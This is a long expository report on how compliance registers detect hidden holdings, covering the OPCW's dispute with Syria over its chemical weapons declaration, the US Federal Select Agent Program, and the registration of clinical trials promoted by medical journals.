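The argument about warning time is convincing, but an accuser still has to know where to look. The weapons that inspectors found in 2026 were at sites in central Syria and the northern coastal area, so a search of Barzah would probably have missed them unless it had uncovered documents that led inspectors to those sites. Assad's government might also have refused entry, but the refusal would at least have been on record.

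### Losing the vote in 2021

In 2018, member states gave the OPCW the new task of identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020, its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one, on a hospital, with chlorine.

In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and every chemical weapon it still had, and to resolve the outstanding issues in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states voted to suspend some of its treaty rights. The Oman Observer reported that 87 countries voted in favour, 15, including Russia, China and Iran, voted against, and 34 abstained. No member state had received such a sanction before, according to Newsday (2026).

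Syria lost its vote in the annual conference of member states and in the Executive Council, and could no longer stand for election to the council or hold office in either body. It remained a member and could still attend meetings and submit documents, and the penalty did not release it from any of its existing obligations under the treaty.

The suspension did not produce the missing declarations, and 19 issues were still open when Assad fell in December 2024, more than three and a half years later. Assad's government probably cared far more about keeping what remained of its weapons programme than about losing influence in The Hague.

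Heavier penalties depended on the Security Council, where Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in February 2017. The United States imposed its own sanctions on 271 employees of the Syrian military research agency and launched air strikes in 2017 and 2018, but neither measure led Syria to complete its declaration. In 2013, by contrast, Syria had a clear way to avoid a threatened strike, which was to join the treaty and hand over its weapons.

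### What inspectors found after Assad

The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began work there the next month. By July they had visited four declared locations and five suspected ones. The director-general told the Executive Council that there was no doubt the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead the OPCW about the extent of the programme.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may also have been connected with them, though not all of these necessarily held weapons. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since returning to Syria and judged that at least four might be declarable.

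Evidence can build up slowly. In August 2025, for example, inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, which contained a warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. They took four more samples in January 2026, and laboratories found a second warfare agent. The OPCW did not give Syria a summary of those results until 11 May, nine months after the first samples.

Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. By June, Syria's UN ambassador put the total at more than 60,000 pages, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Once read, such papers can show inspectors where else to look.

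Obstacles remained despite Syria's cooperation. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Israel had bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, saying this would keep the weapons from "radicals", but the strikes also complicated the search for what remained. In March 2026, OPCW staff had to leave Syria for several weeks because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

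The largest discovery came in May, soon after they returned. A team visiting high-priority undeclared locations found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta in 2013. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports France's caution that the find had only begun to show the size of the hidden programme.

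Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, by consensus and on a proposal that 67 states had sponsored. The 2021 decision had required Syria to first complete every measure the council demanded in 2020. But Syria still had 19 unresolved issues, and the OPCW had reported in May that it had completed none of the required measures. Member states had therefore created an exception through a conference decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the council to restore Syria's rights on the basis of progress.

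The exception makes sense because the original condition had become hard for even a willing government to meet. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that his country can ever submit a fully accurate declaration. Keeping the penalty would have punished the new government for gaps in its predecessor's records. The drawback is that member states have shown they will relax a condition for restoring rights, although Abdulghany notes that they limited the exception to Syria's circumstances.

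It is hard to tell how much the prospect of regaining its rights influenced Syria. The government amended its declaration less than four weeks before the council's decision, but it had already been admitting inspectors for over a year. It also wanted better relations with Western countries. The day before the vote, US officials announced that they would remove Syria from their list of state sponsors of terrorism.

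Destruction began in August 2026, when inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs found in May. The OPCW had not verified the destruction of any Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were empty, as the US representative explained in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September. Destroying them prevents their reuse but doesn't account for the agents that may have been meant to fill them.

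The search continues. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. On 26 November, Syria's state news agency reported that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification.

### Russia's objections

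Russia joined the consensus to restore Syria's rights but rejects much of the OPCW's account. In the Security Council in June 2026, its delegate accused the organisation of assigning blame for the newly found weapons without an adequate investigation. In September, Russia said the OPCW had dragged out the dispute over the declaration for more than ten years to pressure Assad's government.

Russia's most substantial point is that a chemical found in former rebel territory might not have belonged to the state. Armed groups controlled large parts of Syria during the war, and Islamic State fighters used chemical agents, including at Marea in September 2015. If the chemical belonged to someone else, its absence from the 2013 declaration would not show that Assad's government had lied.

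This argument could apply to some finds, such as loose chemicals or cylinders, but is less plausible for aerial bombs, which are of little use to fighters without aircraft. The US representative said the bombs resemble those that delivered sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Rebels could have captured government munitions, but Syria should still have declared any it owned when it joined the treaty. The documents may eventually show who made particular items.

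Russia also objects to an October 2025 decision that allows faster on-site destruction of weapons in exceptional cases, calling it a dangerous precedent. The OPCW acknowledges that haste could destroy evidence of who made or used a weapon, so its consultations with Syria cover how to preserve evidence as well as how to destroy the weapons safely.

### Why the search took twelve years

Inspectors can prove that a declaration is incomplete from a single contradiction, but to find the missing items they need to know where to look. In Syria, the people who knew the locations worked for the government that was hiding the weapons. That government also controlled the archives and could delay a visit by citing the war. After a new government with no motive to hide the weapons took over, inspectors needed about 14 months of visits, interviews and reading documents to find the main cache.

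The main weakness was therefore the small penalty, not detection. In Becker's terms, others were almost certain to discover Assad's breach, because inspectors kept reporting that the declaration was incomplete. But his allies could block stronger measures, so the expected penalty remained small. The new government, by contrast, gained nothing by protecting its predecessor's secrets and could win diplomatic recognition by revealing them.

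Iraq is an earlier example of a programme that came to light only after the state lost control over access. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave IAEA inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been visiting before the war. The IAEA wanted the Additional Protocol so that it would not need a war to uncover the next secret programme. States that accept the protocol must report even nuclear research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, and inspectors can usually visit at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA itself decides when to request a visit, whereas a challenge inspection requires one state to accuse another. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to join.

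## The US register of dangerous pathogens and toxins

The Federal Select Agent Program keeps the US register of laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the program for agents that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), runs it for agents that threaten livestock and crops. Unlike the OPCW, both agencies can inspect a laboratory and act against it without going through another government. Unregistered agents still turn up, often because a departing scientist left samples in a freezer.

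### From controlling shipments to controlling possession

In 1995, a man in Ohio with links to white supremacist groups ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. From 1997, laboratories had to register with CDC before sending or receiving these agents, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to report it.

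In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. Congress first barred certain people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from having select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended registration, which had covered only transfers, to possession and use. The act also gave the Agriculture Department new power to regulate possession of agents that threaten animals and plants.

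### What registration involves

The list of select agents includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague and foot-and-mouth disease, the toxin ricin, and a bacterium that wilts potatoes and tomatoes. Those with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm belong to Tier 1, which has stricter rules. CDC must review its part of the list at least every two years.

Small amounts of toxins are exempt. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a proposed rule, would raise the exempt amount of one group of cone-snail toxins from 100 to 200 milligrams. The agency bases such limits on models of how much an attacker would need. A quantity threshold makes less sense for a living pathogen, because anyone with a few cells can grow more.

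To register, a laboratory lists its agents, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors then visit, and the laboratory may acquire the agents only after the programme issues a certificate, so registration works as a licence. The process can be slow. In 2024 the programme had 15 new applications to review, including two from 2019, and approved seven of the 15.

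The FBI checks everyone who applies for access against its records, and each approval lasts three years. In 2024, it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access. Seven were in the country unlawfully and six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison. Four people appealed, all without success.

A laboratory must renew its registration at least every three years and get approval before it adds an agent or starts a new line of work. To leave the register, it must document that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. The number of registered laboratories has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between then and the end of 2024.

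The Federal Select Agent Program gives these totals in its annual report for 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People approved to handle select agents | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Reports of an agent found in a diagnostic sample | 1,484 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |

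The 196 inspections came close to one for every registered organisation, although some were inspected more than once. By comparison, the OPCW inspected 4% of the industrial sites open to it that year. Some US inspections are unannounced.

Inspections appear to have fallen in 2025, when a lapse in government funding limited the programme's work for 43 days. The programme issued 164 inspection reports that year (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). According to its fuller summary, seven of these covered visits made in 2024, and reports on 12 visits made in December 2025 were still pending at the end of the year, which implies about 169 inspections in 2025.

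In one of the nine losses, the laboratory recovered the missing material. The other eight were record-keeping errors, such as a scientist using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. A "release" can be a spill, a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal. Of the 273 releases in 2024, 231 exposed someone at work to an agent, but nobody fell ill.

Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of those releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Most of the exposures therefore happened in laboratories that the programme does not inspect, typically ones that test samples from patients and animals. Staff there may handle a specimen on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it.

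### Two lists that nobody compared

Under the new regime, anyone who possessed a select agent had to notify the government by October 2002 and then apply for registration by 12 March 2003. A simple comparison of the notifications with the applications would show who had reported having an agent and then failed to register it. A similar comparison of government databases later identified chemical plants that had never reported to their security regulator.

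A year after the deadline, APHIS had not finished comparing notifications with applications, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2005). Its plant health unit had received 31 notifications but only 17 applications. Officials told the auditors that they had reconciled the two, but could not produce documents explaining the difference. Follow-up revealed two organisations that held select agents illegally, one an agent that causes disease in rice and the other an agent that causes wilt in potatoes, tomatoes and other crops.

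The gap was larger at the veterinary unit, which had more than 2,000 notifications but only 73 registrations. Some of the other 1,900 or so laboratories may have complied with the law by registering with CDC, an option open to anyone holding an agent on both departments' lists. The unit could not tell which had done so without CDC's database of notifications, which a security officer at the health department had classified as secret. APHIS was not set up to handle secret material, so the unit did not receive the database until April 2004, after the health department had lowered the classification.

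Even then, the unit ran the comparison only after the auditors sent APHIS a formal alert in June. The comparison turned up two more organisations. One held Eastern equine encephalitis virus, which kills about a third of the people it infects, and had not used it for years. The other had a virus that causes Newcastle disease in birds but did not know whether it was the regulated strain. Initial tests suggested that it was not.

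The comparison confirmed three illegal holders in all, and officials witnessed the destruction of the agents at each. All three had told the government about their agents in 2002, so they were evidently not trying to hide them. A laboratory that had made neither filing would not have appeared on either list. The auditors also found that APHIS had no national database of registered holders, although the 2002 act required one, so it could not easily look up where agents were.

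### How unregistered agents come to light

The most common reporting route starts with a diagnosis. If a hospital tests a patient's blood and finds the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a select agent, it must report the finding, though it did not have to register in advance. For certain agents, the instructions for the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* require an unregistered laboratory to tell the programme immediately and send a form within seven days. The laboratory must then destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory or register itself.

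Unregistered laboratories filed about 360 reports in 2024, which made up 23% of those that CDC received and 44% of those that APHIS received. These reports mostly reveal natural infections. They would expose a secret stock only if it infected someone and a laboratory then identified the cause. Federal law enforcement agencies that seize a select agent must also report it, using a separate version of the Federal Select Agent Program's form.

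The programme's second check is on transfers. It must approve each transfer before the agent moves, and the recipient must already be registered for that agent. Anyone trying to obtain an agent openly has to meet these requirements, which should now block the Ohio order of 1995. Unregistered organisations sent the agents in 75 of the transfers approved in 2024, but 53 of these were imports and the other 22 followed a diagnosis.

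The check misses agents that never move and agents that the holder has collected from nature or made. A commenter on an earlier CDC proposal pointed out that people can readily synthesise cone-snail toxins. In its early years, the check was weak even for shipments. The USDA auditors found that APHIS's permits were too broad to distinguish select agents from other organisms, or to show whether the permit holder belonged to a registered organisation.

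Inspectors can find agents in the wrong room or missing from the inventory, but only at laboratories that have already registered. The programme told the FBI about two discoveries of this kind in 2024. Its report does not separate inspectors' findings from laboratories' own reports, so it is unclear how much inspections contributed.

The inspectors general of the two departments run confidential reporting systems that anyone can use, but between them they received only one report about select agents in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015. That is a very low rate, given that nearly 9,000 people are approved to handle the agents. Serious problems may be rare, or staff may prefer to tell their employer. The systems mostly serve people who work around registered agents and know the rules. Someone who notices an odd private laboratory may never have heard of these systems.

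The remaining route is self-reporting by people who find an agent they did not know they had. CDC counts at least 100 such reports between 2003 and early 2024, or about five a year. Many of the samples came from studies by staff who had left without handing them over. Some were labeled with obsolete names, and some came from work that had stopped decades before the rules existed.

The programme's rules should prevent part of this. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* lists failing to check the full inventory when a lead scientist leaves as a moderate violation. But this duty applies only to agents that a laboratory has registered, so it does not cover a box in the freezer of a department that has never registered anything.

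### Smallpox in a cold room

The best-known discovery came on 1 July 2014 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. Staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used a laboratory on the campus, were clearing a cold-storage room before a move when they found 12 boxes containing 327 vials, most apparently from the 1950s. Six were labelled "variola", the virus that causes smallpox.

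Under an international agreement, only two laboratories may keep smallpox virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia. CDC collected the vials, confirmed that all six contained smallpox DNA and grew live virus from two of them. It later destroyed the vials in front of World Health Organization observers. There was no sign that anyone had been infected.

The FDA had taken over the laboratory from NIH in 1972, and the boxes had evidently come with it. The collection went unnoticed until 2014, through the 2002 notification, the 2003 registration deadline and 11 years of the programme's work, even though many people on the federal campus knew the rules.

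After the accidental find, NIH searched all its laboratories and found a bottle of ricin about a century old, along with samples of botulinum toxin and of the bacteria that cause plague, tularaemia and melioidosis, a tropical infection. In August 2014, the White House urged federal laboratories and those with federal funding to check their own inventories. Searching every freezer is slow, but it is one of the few methods that can find forgotten material, because it doesn't depend on suspicion or a prior declaration.

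A larger fine would not make laboratory staff report a vial they have forgotten. Becker's calculation applies only once somebody finds it. That person can report the vial and invite questions about how long it has been there, or put it in the steriliser and tell nobody. Sterilising it takes about an hour and is unlikely to be discovered if nobody else knew about the vial.

### A form for reporting discoveries

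A rule that CDC proposed in January 2024 would require anyone who has a select agent not covered by a registration or exemption to report the discovery immediately on a new Form 6. A registered laboratory would also have to report finding a select agent not listed in its inventory.

The rule has moved slowly. In December 2024, CDC finalized the proposed changes to the list of agents but left the other proposals to a separate action. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary, reports that the agency published a further notice on Form 6 on 8 September 2026 and took comments until 9 November. Until now, people have reported discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which fits them badly because a laboratory that reports a discovery has found something it didn't know it had.

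A standard form should produce better statistics on where forgotten agents come from, but it is less certain to produce more reports. CDC says it wants the form partly to assess violations, and it notes in its proposal that unregistered possession can bring civil, criminal or administrative penalties. That gives a laboratory manager who fears penalties a reason to destroy the agent without reporting it. An explicit promise of leniency for prompt, honest reports would probably do more than the form to make reporting complete.

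### Penalties on paper

The programme can choose from a range of sanctions, which it uses sparingly:

| Action | When it applies | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Serious or repeated failings that the laboratory agrees to fix on a supervised timetable | 1 new plan |
| Suspension | Imminent danger to health or security | None |
| Revocation | The laboratory cannot or will not comply | None |
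| Referral for a civil fine | Serious violations | 1 |
| Notice to the FBI | Security problems and possible crimes | 14 |

The programme can also order a laboratory to stop a particular activity immediately, which is more severe than a corrective plan but less severe than a full suspension. It did so twice in 2025. A suspended laboratory may keep its agents in secure storage but may not work with them.

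The threat of losing permission to work with select agents is strong for a laboratory whose staff, grants and contracts depend on them. Unregistered holders have no registration to lose, so the government has to rely on fines and prosecution against them.

Civil and criminal penalties can both be severe. The 2002 act allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the holder belongs to one of the groups that the law bars from access. The word "knowingly" protects people who inherit a select agent without realising it, but only until they learn what they have. For smallpox virus, the minimum sentence is 25 years.

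Actual sentences have been lighter. In 2014, a student at Georgetown University in Washington made ricin in his dormitory room and showed it to another student, who told a member of the residence staff. He pleaded guilty to unregistered possession and was sentenced to a year and a day. Authorities learned of the case from a tip rather than from the programme's reporting systems.

A prosecution in Georgia failed because of a drafting error. In 2017, a man drove to a hospital and said he had been exposed to ricin, and prosecutors charged him with possessing it without registration. The criminal statute defined select agents by citing numbered sections of the health department's regulations, but officials had since reorganised the regulations, and ricin was no longer in those sections. A judge dismissed the charge in 2018. Congress corrected the law the following year, but for more than a decade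 the main criminal penalty for unregistered possession had apparently not covered ricin, one of the best-known poisons on the list.

### Texas A&M and the records request

The programme's most famous penalty was imposed on a registered laboratory that had failed to report accidents. In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to it. The university was required to report the infection to CDC but did not.

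Edward Hammond ran the Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that monitored research on biological weapons agents. He asked the university for its safety records under the Texas public information law. In April 2007, with the request pending, the university reported the infection to CDC, more than a year late. Hammond then obtained records showing that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, which the university had not reported either.

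CDC suspended all the university's select agent work at the end of June 2007. Its inspectors then found many further violations, including missing vials, unapproved experiments and people who had access without clearance. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine, then the largest in the programme's history. The suspension lasted more than seven months, which may well have hurt a large research university more than the fine.

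Hammond succeeded because the university had recorded the incidents and state law let outsiders request the records. Such laws cover only public bodies, so commercial companies, which made up 17% of registered organisations in 2024, do not have to answer these requests. Hammond also could not have got a list of laboratories from federal agencies, because the 2002 act forbids them to disclose who holds which agents and where. This secrecy makes theft harder, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the register is complete.

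### When the list changes

*Brucella*, the bacterium in the Texas A&M case, came off the list in January 2025. In its 2024 proposal, CDC argued that the three listed species rarely kill, rarely spread between people and respond to antibiotics. Most of those who commented on the idea had supported it, many because the rules had slowed research on livestock vaccines.

One commenter objected that hospitals would stop reporting laboratory exposures to the bacterium. In 2024, the three species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 diagnostic reports that CDC received, or 17%. The programme no longer requires those reports, so a fall in the total after 2024 would not mean that laboratories had become less honest or the disease rarer.

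Keeping a freezer of *Brucella* in an unregistered laboratory was illegal in December 2024, but by February 2025 the rules no longer covered the same material. Better detection can address illegal possession, but only a change to the list would bring the *Brucella* back under the rules.

### The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found freezers, medical equipment and people in laboratory coats. The business made and sold pregnancy and Covid-19 tests. It had no local permit, and neither the city nor the county had known it was there.

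Local officials later found nearly 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of vials, many unlabeled or labeled in code. According to a November 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, labels on other containers named pathogens including HIV and the parasite that causes malaria. CDC visited in May 2023 and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels. It reported no sign of select agents.

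If the labels were accurate and complete, the laboratory had nothing to declare under the Select Agent Program's rules, although it broke other rules. HIV and malaria parasites can make people very ill, but they are not select agents, and no federal law required a privately funded laboratory to register because it held them.

The labels may not have been complete, however. CDC tested none of the samples, for which the House committee sharply criticised it. The committee also reported that officials found a freezer marked "Ebola", a Tier 1 agent, with unlabelled silver bags inside. The mark is weak evidence, since a second-hand freezer can keep its old label. But CDC's experience with discovered agents shows that labels are often out of date, and a laboratory that hides its existence from the city may not label its vials accurately. Local authorities destroyed the material in 2023, so nobody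 can now establish whether any of it belonged on the register.

Each federal agency had a narrow role. CDC can demand registration only if it finds a select agent, the FBI needed evidence of a crime, and the FDA regulates the medical tests the business sold. The city and county therefore had to rely mainly on building and public health rules to enter the warehouse and clear it. The criminal case concerned the tests, not unregistered pathogens. Federal prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, in October 2023 with distributing misbranded tests and lying to the FDA, and later added fraud charges over the sale of Covid-19 tests.

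Zhu has been convicted but not sentenced. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reported in August that the court had postponed sentencing to allow a motion for a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that sentencing was delayed again in October.

At the end of January 2026, while Zhu was in custody, police and FBI agents searched a second site, a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu, and found refrigerators containing vials and unidentified liquids. This time investigators sent more than 1,000 samples to a federal laboratory for analysis. The tests can show whether the house held a select agent, a question that remained open in Reedley. Keeping one there would have been illegal, but if there was none, the register did not cover the house, whatever else it contained.

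The Reedley case led Representatives Jim Costa and Kevin Kiley of California to introduce the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act. The bill would require suppliers of highly infectious agents to log their buyers and federal agencies to review gaps in their oversight of private laboratories. The log would give investigators an outside record to compare with what a laboratory says it holds, including pathogens that are not select agents. It would not cover anything a laboratory grows from patients' samples or gets in a freezer it buys with the contents still inside.

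## How medical journals got clinical trials registered

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing patients who receive it with patients who do not. A large public register of trials opened in 2000, but most trials were missing from it until a group of medical journals announced that they would not publish results from unregistered trials. The journals had no legal power to require registration, but the register grew by 73% in the five months around their deadline. Researchers have since measured how many trials are still missing. Neither the OPCW nor the Federal Select Agent Program can give an equivalent figure for its own register.

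### Hidden results and changed outcomes

Doctors judge a drug by the trials they can read about. If a company runs five trials and publishes only the two in which its drug worked, the drug appears never to have failed. In *Clinical trial registration*, a joint statement by journal editors, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2004) accepted that journals were partly to blame for selective publication. Editors, like researchers, preferred trials that showed a large benefit and had little interest in inconclusive ones. Results that threatened someone's financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden.

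A published trial can also mislead if its researchers change the primary outcome after seeing the results. Every trial should have a primary outcome, the main effect it is designed to measure, such as deaths within 30 days. Suppose researchers test a drug that does nothing and measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the researchers then present that outcome as the one they had planned to test, readers will mistake a chance result for an effect of the drug.

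This practice is known as outcome switching. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) compared the trial plans that two Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995 with the articles later published on those trials. It confirmed that researchers reported outcomes selectively. Until then, the evidence for this had come from individual cases.

### What an entry contains, and when

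A dated public entry guards against both problems, because anyone can see that the trial exists and compare its stated outcome with the published one. In *Update on Trials Registration* (2005), De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues adopted a list of 20 items drawn up at a World Health Organization meeting. The items include the sponsor, the funders, the condition, the treatment, who may take part, the planned number of participants, and the primary outcome and when it will be measured. A vague outcome such as "clinical response" lets the researchers decide later what counts as a response, so a good entry gives a specific one, such as "mortality from any cause at 30 days".

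Researchers must register a trial before the first participant enrols, when the sponsor does not yet know the results. A company that runs ten trials and hopes to publish only the successes therefore has to register all ten, including those it would later have preferred to hide. If a journal accepts trials registered after they ended, the company can wait for the results and register only the trials that succeeded.

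### The editors' deadline

A 1997 US law already required registration of trials testing whether experimental drugs worked against serious or life-threatening conditions. As a result, the National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 and let researchers from any country register any kind of trial. In September 2004, the editors judged that registries still held only a small proportion of trials.

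The 11 member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would not consider a trial for publication unless it was in a free public registry. Trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 had to be registered by the start of enrolment, and those already under way had until 13 September 2005. The editors exempted early studies of a drug's toxicity and of how the body processes it.

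Staff at the library that runs ClinicalTrials.gov counted its entries before and after the deadline. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, reported these totals:

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Trials of treatments, by who registered them: | | |
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
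| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |

Most of the growth came in the weeks around 13 September, which suggests that the editors' rule caused it. The biggest rise was among universities and similar bodies, whose researchers need publications for their careers. Also, many of the newly registered trials were not covered by the 1997 law. Such trials made up 45% of those that companies added over the summer, compared with 4% of the company trials on the register in May.

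Other pressures to register trials were building at the same time. Undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller rofecoxib had alarmed the public, and members of Congress introduced bills in February and June 2005 to widen the legal duty to register. The drug industry's trade association had planned its own trials database for October 2004, as BioCentury reported in *Journals to require trial registration* (2004). These pressures may well have persuaded some companies to register, but they do less to explain the rush in mid-September or the new university entries, about half of which were for trials outside the United States.

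Part of the jump came from years' worth of ongoing trials that had to be registered at once. But registrations continued afterwards. *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reports 36,249 trials on the site, from about 140 countries.

The editors' threat worked without inspectors because a researcher who wants to publish must submit the trial to an editor, who can ask for its registration number. In Becker's terms, the chance of detection is close to 100% if the editor checks, and the penalty is the loss of a publication after years of work. A researcher who never submits the trial to a journal faces no chance of detection and no penalty.

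### Vague entries

Some companies complied with the registration requirement without revealing much. The 1997 law required them to name the treatment but did not specify how informative the name had to be. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials on the site had an entry such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. GlaxoSmithKline did the same in 53 of 104 trials and Pfizer in 22 of 75.

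That month the editors publicly complained about such entries and warned that they would consider them inadequate. By October only one of Merck's 184 trials still had a vague name, but 48 of GlaxoSmithKline's 232 trials did.

Companies were less forthcoming about the primary outcome, which the registry let them leave blank. They left it blank in 24% of the trials they added that summer. Novartis filled in the field for 8 of its 239 new trials and Pfizer for 221 of 224. Zarin and colleagues examined 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies and found that only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time. An outcome without these details is hard to check against the published article.

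### Checking published trials against the registry

To estimate what share of trials is unregistered, researchers take a list of trials compiled for another purpose and look for each one in the registries.

Published articles are the easiest list of trials to get. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in leading journals in 2008. Of these, 89 (28%) had no registration, 48 were registered only after the trial ended, and 39 were registered in time but with a missing or unclear primary outcome. The remaining 147 (46%) were adequately registered. This figure overstates compliance with the editors' rule, because the study accepted any registration made before the trial ended, whereas the rule required it before enrolment.

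Not all of these journals belonged to the editors' committee, whose members were mostly general medical journals, but many others had adopted its policy. The results show that leading journals often published trials that failed the committee's test.

Mathieu and colleagues then compared the registered and published outcomes of the 147 adequate trials and found discrepancies in 46 (31%). They could assess the effect in 23 of these, and in 19 the change favoured a statistically significant result. If changes were equally likely to go either way, 19 or more of 23 would favour significance in about one in 770 samples. Some changes may have had good reasons, but such changes alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Registration made the discrepancies visible, but the journals had still published the articles.

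### Starting from ethics approvals

A list of published articles omits unpublished trials. Ethics committees have a better list because they review trials before anyone knows the results. Their files are usually confidential, so researchers need the committees' cooperation to see them.

For *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (2025), Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues obtained the plans of 347 trials that committees in Switzerland, Britain, Germany and Canada approved in 2016. They checked any registration number in the plan. If there was none, they searched four registries or registry databases by title, treatment and type of patient, and then tried Google. They last searched in July 2024, which gave researchers about eight and a half years to register.

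They found no entry for 20 of the trials (5.8%), and another 33 (9.5%) were registered only after the first participant had enrolled. About 8% of company trials were unregistered or late, compared with 23% of trials run by universities and hospitals. The overall rates had hardly changed since the team's earlier study of trials approved in 2012, in which 5.9% were unregistered and 10.1% were late.

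Of the 98 trials without a journal article, 18 (18%) were unregistered, compared with only 2 of the 249 (0.8%) with one. This difference is consistent with journals being able to influence only people who want to publish. It could also have a simpler cause, since researchers who abandon a trial may neither register it nor write it up. Speich and colleagues note that some of the 20 unregistered trials may never have enrolled anyone, in which case the true share of unregistered trials would be lower.

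Other studies of this kind suggest that progress has stalled. HealthExec, a trade publication, reports on a study in which 61% of 113 trials approved in 2007 had registered within a month of starting. Of the trials approved in 2016, 85% had registered before enrolment. But in *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* (2023), Klatte, Sluka and colleagues found that 78% of a set of Swiss trials approved between 2016 and 2020 had registered before enrolment, and about 9% were not registered.

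### Ethics committees and a reminder email

Ethics committees can also require registration, since researchers need their approval whether or not they plan to publish. In Britain, registration is a condition of that approval. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the system in England, checked compliance in its *Clinical Trial Registration Audit Report* (2020). The audit covered 581 studies approved in the first half of 2017, excluding most drug trials because the medicines regulator registered those itself. After searching its own records and Google, the HRA still had no registration details for 183 studies, so it emailed the people responsible for them.

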